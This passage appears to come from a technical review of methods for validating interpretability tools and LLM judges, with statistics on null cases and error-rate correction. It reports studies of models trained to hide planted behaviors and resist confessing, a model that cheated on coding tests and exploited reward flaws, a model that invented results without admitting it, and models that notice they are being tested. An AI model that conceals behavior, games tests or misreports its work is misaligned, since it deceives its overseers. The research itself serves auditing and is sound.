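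The unequal frequencies explain how an autoencoder can miss most features and still reconstruct the data fairly well. The most common features were active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common fraction *f* of features then accounts for a share of all activity equal to about

1 − 10^(−4.3f).

For *f* = 0.08, this is 55%. The autoencoders captured much of what usually happens because they recovered almost exclusively common features. An auditor looking for a rare behavior would care more about the other 92% of features.

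The experiment assumes that activations are sums of a few independent features, which is the theory behind sparse autoencoders. It is a bad sign that sparse autoencoders failed on data that fits the theory so well, but the percentages may not hold for real networks, where features can be related to one another.

### Networks compiled from programs

Artificial activations have known contents but don't compute anything. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For example, a program might calculate what share of the letters so far are "x" by marking each "x" and then averaging the marks. Researchers know which components of the compiled network carry out each step, so a tool that searches for circuits should return those components and no others. The components that carry out the steps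 serve as positive controls, and the rest serve as null cases.

Tracr keeps a program's variables in separate dimensions of the compiled network, while trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. A tool could therefore work on compiled networks but fail on trained ones. The InterpBench benchmark tries to narrow this gap by training networks to follow a known program. Researchers swap an internal value between two inputs and train the network until its output changes as it would in the program. They also train the components outside the intended circuit to have no effect. The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary network, although a person still chose the algorithm.

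### Models trained to hide a behavior

In an auditing test, researchers plant a behavior in a full-sized language model and an investigator tries to discover it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 14 behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B with either example conversations or invented documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers alone or by also penalizing confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

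An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It generated varied pieces of text for the model to continue and didn't look inside the model.

Tools that read or alter activations helped with only one kind of model. These are the average effects of five such tools:

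| How the behavior was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalized | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalized | −3.8 points |

An audit can fail even when the tool finds the evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, and a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditing agent didn't connect these features to the cheating and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

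Success rates on planted behaviors also leave out most false alarms, since a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. One tool meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to misalignment they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Measuring false alarms properly would require a model with nothing to find. The original Llama model doesn't fully meet that requirement, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove its existing quirks.

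A newer tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), has done better in one audit. It consists of two language models. One, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a short description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using an NLA to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that supplied its reward. The model had learned about the flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford paper. Agents with the NLA could identify this cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

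This NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the fictional paper. Its descriptions might have come from those weights rather than from the activations. An auditor could use the information either way, because both sources are versions of the altered model. But this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the tool can read activations. Running the same NLA on activations from the unaltered Haiku would help distinguish the two explanations.

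### Two texts with the same beginning

A left-to-right language model calculates its activation at each position only from the tokens up to that position:

hₜ = F(x₁, …, xₜ).

Nothing later in the text can affect hₜ. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses this property to check a new model design by replacing every token after position *t* with a random one and confirming that the output at *t* stays the same, apart from rounding.

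The property also implies a test for interpretability tools, though not an established one:

1. Write two texts that share a beginning and then diverge. For example, "Maria opened the letter and learned that her application had been" could continue with "accepted" or "rejected".
2. Run the model on both texts, and apply the tool many times to the shared part of each.
3. Compare the two sets of descriptions.

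The activations are identical, so the descriptions must follow the same distribution. Suppose someone reads a description and guesses the ending, choosing "accepted" with probability *a*. This probability is the same for both texts. If each ending occurs equally often, the reader is right with probability

½a + ½(1 − a) = ½.

A reader who is right in 64 of 100 independent trials is almost three standard errors above chance, which would suggest that information about the ending has leaked into the descriptions.

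A tool that reads only one activation from the shared opening passes automatically, so the test mainly checks whether the rest of the procedure uses information from the ending. For example, a program might average activations over the whole text, or a researcher might choose the best of several descriptions after reading the ending. The shared opening must match token by token, because the last letters before the split can merge with the letters after it into a different token.

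Passing doesn't show that the descriptions are true. A tool might mention acceptance 80% of the time for both texts, which could be accurate, since language models predict what comes next and their activations can contain those predictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a prediction when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead and used the difference to alter the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common new rhymes. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the model's choice.

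A researcher can separate good guesses from inventions by having the model continue the shared beginning many times. If the model writes "accepted" in 80 of 100 continuations, a tool that mentions acceptance about as often may be reporting the model's prediction. If the tool names a university that rarely appears in the continuations, it is probably inventing the name. A match doesn't prove that the tool read the prediction from the activation, because a verbalizer is itself a language model and might make the same prediction on its own.

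### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two older methods for putting activations into words. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's prompt, usually without extra training. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone, the same as LIT and more than Patchscopes (38%). A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method extracts anything from the activations beyond what a model can work out from the text.

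The researchers next invented people with made-up favorite foods, drinks and other preferences, and taught these facts to the model under study but not to the verbalizer. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The researchers then taught the facts only to the verbalizer. Both methods should now have scored zero, but LIT answered between 12% and 45% of questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets several attempts at each question, but none could have come from the model under study.

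NLAs have passed a test in which they could not have read the answer from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, but their descriptions still named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts were the same for all three words and only the models' weights differed, so the information had to come from the activations.

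A verbalizer that often mentions the moon, whichever model it is describing, would seem to succeed on the moon model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by counting how often the descriptions of one model mention words planted in the others.

NLAs can also reveal knowledge that nobody planted. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book excerpt or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen does not use when asked directly, but the verbalizer had extra training, which could explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better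 than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might gain little from the descriptions.

### Claims that the text does not support

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic into separate claims and had an LLM judge compare each one with the source text. The judge found between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted or unsupported. In an example from one Qwen NLA, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, among other names.

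These descriptions are still informative. Given only a description, a judge picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activation, and a false detail of the right general kind can help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recover the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the reconstruction was working, not that the descriptions were good.

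The figure of 76% to 93% probably overstates how much the NLAs invent. The judge compared claims only with the text, so it could count a correct report of the model's prediction of later text as unsupported. Comparing the claims with the model's own continuations, as in the shared-beginning test, would help to separate such reports from inventions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which an LLM judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This improved accuracy substantially but made the NLA worse at naming concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they applied the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

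NLAs are most useful for finding out what the text doesn't show, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. As a control, they used 50 transcripts of people's ordinary coding work with Claude. Two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those, Claude had never mentioned being tested. With only 50 control transcripts, however, the true rate for ordinary work could be as high as about 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% is not clearly different from the control.

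Tools that read activations matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey gives this as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

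### Asking a model whether it notices

Researchers can also plant a concept, such as the ocean, by adding a vector that represents it to a model's activations. They then ask the model itself whether it notices an unusual thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes report what had been added.

The result means little without control trials in which nothing is added. If a model answers yes in 30 of 100 trials with an added concept and in 28 of 100 without one, it has shown no ability to tell the difference. Adding a vector might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Researchers can check for this by asking an unrelated question whose answer is plainly no while the vector is in place.

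Naming the right concept isn't enough to show that a model noticed the added vector either, because an ocean vector can make it write about the ocean regardless. The evidence is stronger if the model reports something unusual before it writes any word connected with the concept. A random vector of the same size is another useful control for whether the model names the right concept, but not for whether it detects a disturbance, because adding a random vector is also a disturbance and a model that reports one is right.

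Bazzani and Mossing ran a version of this test on NLAs, using 58 concepts. An NLA that read activations from many layers named the concepts more often than one that read only layer 24. They don't find this surprising, because they had added the concepts at layer 12.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

A tool that finds planted behavior may not help with behavior a model picked up in ordinary training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts and ran experiments to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

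They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. They already knew the right answers from the experiments. Access to NLAs, sparse autoencoders or *activation oracles*, which answer questions about activations, did not make the agent more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. This held for agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

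Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behavior is easier to find because it appears in the activations as something that isn't in the prompt. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an auditor can look for concepts that are active but never mentioned. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was already in the prompt, so the tool had to show that the input names caused the error. Among edits that changed a behavior, the NLA's descriptions stated such a causal link for only 0.6%.

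The contrast between planted and learned behavior also involves a change of task, from naming a hidden behavior to predicting the effect of an edit. Tools might fail at the second task on planted behaviors too. But Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems are more spread out, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. Their results differed greatly between training methods even when the planted behavior was the same.

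One alternative is to construct the situation without modifying the model. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it made up a result without admitting it. The researchers knew the result was false, even though nobody had trained the model to invent it. Some NLA descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the records as fake. The scores varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs, so the researchers used this test only to study how averaging activations over longer passages affects detection.

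## What the test results say about ordinary cases

Usami and colleagues' two Qwen judges did not name a winner in any of 102 comparisons of identical answers. A judge that wrongly names a winner in one of every 50 such comparisons, on average, would still have about a one in eight chance of making no errors in 102, so this result doesn't show that the judges never make this error.

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

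p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Cases, all without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 102 | 2.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to papers from 1934 and 1983. A few errors raise the bound quickly. For example, gpt-oss made two errors in 102 cases with identical answers, which gives a bound of 6.0%.

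*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful output from a model. A clean result on such a test is much stronger evidence against a common fault than against a rare one. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular test set. If the rate is one in 100, the chance falls to 0.5%.

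Readers can calculate a bound only if they know how many cases were tested. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report such zeros. It notes that "0%" without a denominator may not mean zero events, because a small rate can round down to 0%. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, which cannot be counted as independent cases in the formula.

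### Cases from the same template

Test builders often write a few templates and fill in different names or numbers. If an evaluator handles one case from a template correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so each extra case adds less information. The usual adjustment divides the number of cases by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases per template and ρ measures how closely results within a template agree (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same). Suppose 300 cases come from 12 templates with 25 cases each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 300 cases are worth about 88, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 1.0% to 3.3%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

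A run with no errors contains no information about ρ, so the tester must get a value from other data. The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which counts each template once and gives an upper bound of 22%. In the extreme case, 40 repeats of one prompt count as a single observation, and the upper bound after 40 correct verdicts is 95% instead of 7%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tests a fault-finding procedure on a simulated system. The procedure reported no false faults in 54 combinations of a component and a level of demand, which gives an upper bound of 5.4% on its rate of false faults. But the combinations involved only 20 components, so the paper bases its safety claim on that smaller count, which gives a bound of 13.9%.

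Ordinary error bars can be badly wrong when test cases come in correlated groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a perfectly correlated group as one observation. These don't help when an evaluator makes no errors, because the standard error is then zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

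### Passing by never flagging anything

These bounds cannot expose a detector that never flags anything, because each added null case only improves its bound. The least anyone should require of an evaluator is therefore

sensitivity + specificity > 1,

which is the same as requiring the sensitivity to exceed the false-positive rate. An evaluator that ignores its input and flags 30% of cases at random has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, so the sum is exactly 1. The sum is also 1 for an evaluator that never flags anything and for one that always does.

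Youden's *J* is the share of invalid feedback a judge catches plus the share of valid feedback it accepts, minus 1. For the judges of programming feedback that Jain and colleagues tested, *J* is typically about 0.2. According to the study's project page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%), so its *J* was 0.37.

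A search that finds nothing in a real system raises the same question. Suppose a red-team procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur notes that measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, and that laboratories often build such models but almost never report this rate.

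### Estimating the true share

Once both error rates are known, a researcher can correct the share of cases that an evaluator flags. Let π be the true share of cases with the property, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The flagged share *g* follows the formula given earlier for a monitor's flag rate:

g = πs + (1 − π)f.

Solving for π gives

π = (g − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

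If a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 20% of web pages, the true share of AI-written pages is 0.19/0.71, or 26.8%. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to a 1% false-positive rate but measured 4.5% on old English-only pages. At that rate, the true share is 0.155/0.675, or 23.0%. The uncorrected 20% is too low in both cases because the detector misses more AI-written pages than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

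The formula can give an impossible answer, such as −2.2% when the assumed false-positive rate is 4.5% and 3% of pages are flagged. This can happen by chance when the true share is near zero, but it can also mean that the assumed false-positive rate doesn't apply to these pages. People often set negative estimates to zero, which hides this possible mismatch.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that flagged nothing in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, and argues that no correction can recover the true share of defects from such a result. The correction formula fails here, but knowing what fraction of defects the judge catches would still give an upper bound. If a judge flags none of 100 independent conversations, its flag rate is probably below 3%. If it also catches at least 20% of defects, the share of defective conversations is probably below about 15%.

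### How many flags are right

An evaluator can estimate a share well and still be unreliable about individual cases. Suppose only 1% of pages are AI-written, and the detector has the same 72% sensitivity and 4.5% false-positive rate. For 10,000 pages, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Human-written | 446 | 9,454 | 9,900 |

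Only 72 of the 518 flags are right, or about 14%. If 23% of pages were AI-written, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be right.

A small null test gives only limited assurance. Even with no false positives in 102 null cases, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.9%. At that rate, if 1% of pages were AI-written, four out of five flags would be wrong.

Evaluators need far lower false-positive rates to measure rarer problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where one item in 1,000 breaks the rules. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flags are false, and the uncorrected estimate of violations is 90% too high. Confirming that an evaluator's false-positive rate is that low would take nearly 3,000 null cases without an error.

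### Uncertainty in corrected results

The corrected share depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. If *n* is the number of ordinary cases, m₀ the number of null cases and m₁ the number of positive controls, its variance is approximately

[ g(1 − g)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

Take the detector that flags 20% of pages, and suppose researchers ran it on 5,000 ordinary pages, 200 null cases and 200 positive controls. The corrected estimate is 23.0%, give or take 4.2 percentage points. Based on the 5,000 pages alone, the margin would be about 1 point. The null cases contribute the most uncertainty. Raising their number to 2,000, which is often easy to do, would reduce the margin to 2.9 points.

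*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a refined version of this interval. In its simulations, intervals around a judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The paper also compares using a judge with having the people who label the calibration cases label ordinary cases instead. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of models, none of the seven judges gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone would have. Constructed cases change this comparison because people don't need to label them.

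Using constructed cases also restricts the choice of method for correcting the judge's score. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, starts with that score and adds the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts on a labeled sample. This works if the sample has the same mix of good and bad answers as the ordinary cases, but constructed sets usually don't. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use any mix because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same on the constructed and ordinary cases.

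It is risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, using two LLM judges. The judges' *J* was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better.

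A small *J* makes such mistakes worse because the formula divides by it. If the true share is 23%, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by about 1.1 points when *J* is 0.675 and by nearly nine when *J* is 0.09. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting *J* for each model before trusting a correction.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to apply the correction to clustered data. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made the same point. On 164 labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time sampling whole papers at random and randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity.

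This kind of resampling fails if the evaluator made no errors on the null cases, because every simulated false-positive rate is then zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* avoids the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count. Zero errors in 102 cases then becomes one error in 104.

Researchers can also combine several judges. On the AICET team's task, majority voting among 14 judges misestimated a model's share of valid feedback by up to 14.8 percentage points. Treating feedback as invalid if at least four judges flagged it reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from five human-labeled sets reduced it to 1.2 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the share by maximum likelihood under constraints on the judge's error rates.

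### Whether the error rates carry over

All these calculations assume that an evaluator errs as often on ordinary cases as on constructed ones. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test result puts no limit on the error rate in use. An evaluator might fail only on a kind of case that is missing from the test but makes up most of the evaluator's work.

If the 102 null cases fairly represent only 90% of ordinary cases, and nothing is known about the other 10%, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.9 × 2.9% + 10%, or 12.6%.

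Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. The researchers planted 480 errors in correct answers. The system withheld every answer with an error that a fixed rule could detect, and 70–90% of those with errors that only an LLM judge could detect. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model itself had produced. It had also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers before the researchers planted any errors, so it seems to have been only slightly better than chance at telling the model's wrong answers from its correct ones.

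The gap between constructed and ordinary cases can be smaller. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge of AI-written clinical notes scored 0.939 on false statements the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors selected by physicians. In a separate test for missing information, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate were both much higher on real notes from commercial vendors than on constructed notes, so a threshold chosen on the constructed notes would have been wrong for the real ones. The real notes were missing more facts on average, which may explain some of the increase in detection.

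Constructed cases can also be harder for a judge than ordinary ones. An honest model would almost never write anything like the constant answer that Zheng and colleagues crafted, so that answer's high win rate is weak evidence of how often the judge erred on normal answers.

Sometimes the difference lies in how the case reaches the evaluator. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write fixes for real software bugs and rate each fix for correctness. They used the projects' own tests to determine which fixes worked, then used AUROC (the AUC described earlier) to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones.

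GPT-5's ratings of its own fixes had an AUROC of 0.99 when it saw each fix in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of working ones.

A fixed test set would have missed the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect depends mainly on the code appearing as the model's own earlier output. Developers can largely avoid the effect by asking for the rating in a new conversation. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

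Even an AUROC of 0.99 may overstate a monitor's ability. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) notes that when the answers come from different problems, a monitor can raise its AUROC just by recognizing which problems are easy. Khullar and colleagues used one fix per bug, so this could have raised all their scores, but it would not explain the fall in AUROC.

A false-positive rate can also depend on conditions that seem irrelevant. Zhu and Chang ran a detector of changes in system traffic on fault-free data at three levels of demand, with 15 samples at each. It raised 15 alarms at one level, none at the second and 14 at the third, for a pooled rate of 64%. The researchers had set up the detector using data from the second level only. The samples from the other two levels contained no faults, but their traffic had changed from that baseline, so they were not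 null cases for a detector of change.

The safest null cases come from the population the evaluator will judge, such as old web pages or old admissions essays. For other evaluators, researchers can label a small random sample of ordinary cases and compare the error rates. The sample has to be random because an evaluator may do worse on the cases that matter most, such as posts that many people see.

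### When the test becomes a target

A published test set loses value as developers use it to improve their evaluators. Visokay and colleagues' main detector, for instance, looked far more sensitive when they included a benchmark from the same collection as its training data. Usami and colleagues chose test questions they had not used before, but acknowledge that their judges may have seen those questions in training because the benchmark is public.

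Developers can overfit a test without training on it, by trying several prompts and keeping one that passes. An evaluator with a true false-positive rate of 5% has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent null cases. If a developer tries ten prompts with that same rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. The usual upper bound on the false-positive rate doesn't apply to a prompt selected this way.

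One remedy is to divide the 5% in the formula by the number of prompts tried. With ten prompts, a clean result on 102 cases then supports a bound of 5.1% instead of 2.9%. This works only if the developer chooses the prompts beforehand and reports all of them. If someone kept rewriting a prompt after reading the failures, the developer needs a new set of cases.

For many constructed cases, a tester can publish the method for making them and generate a new set for each evaluation, but a developer can also tune an evaluator to the method itself. For example, a developer could add a rule that calls a tie whenever two texts are identical, and the judge would pass every future duplicate test without getting any better at comparing different answers. Retraining a judge to reject a known list of empty phrases carries a similar risk, since Lyu and colleagues found a judge that rejected most such phrases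 but accepted a single brace.

Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test sets private and control access to them. Developers would then learn their scores without seeing the cases, though they could still select for a good score by submitting repeatedly.
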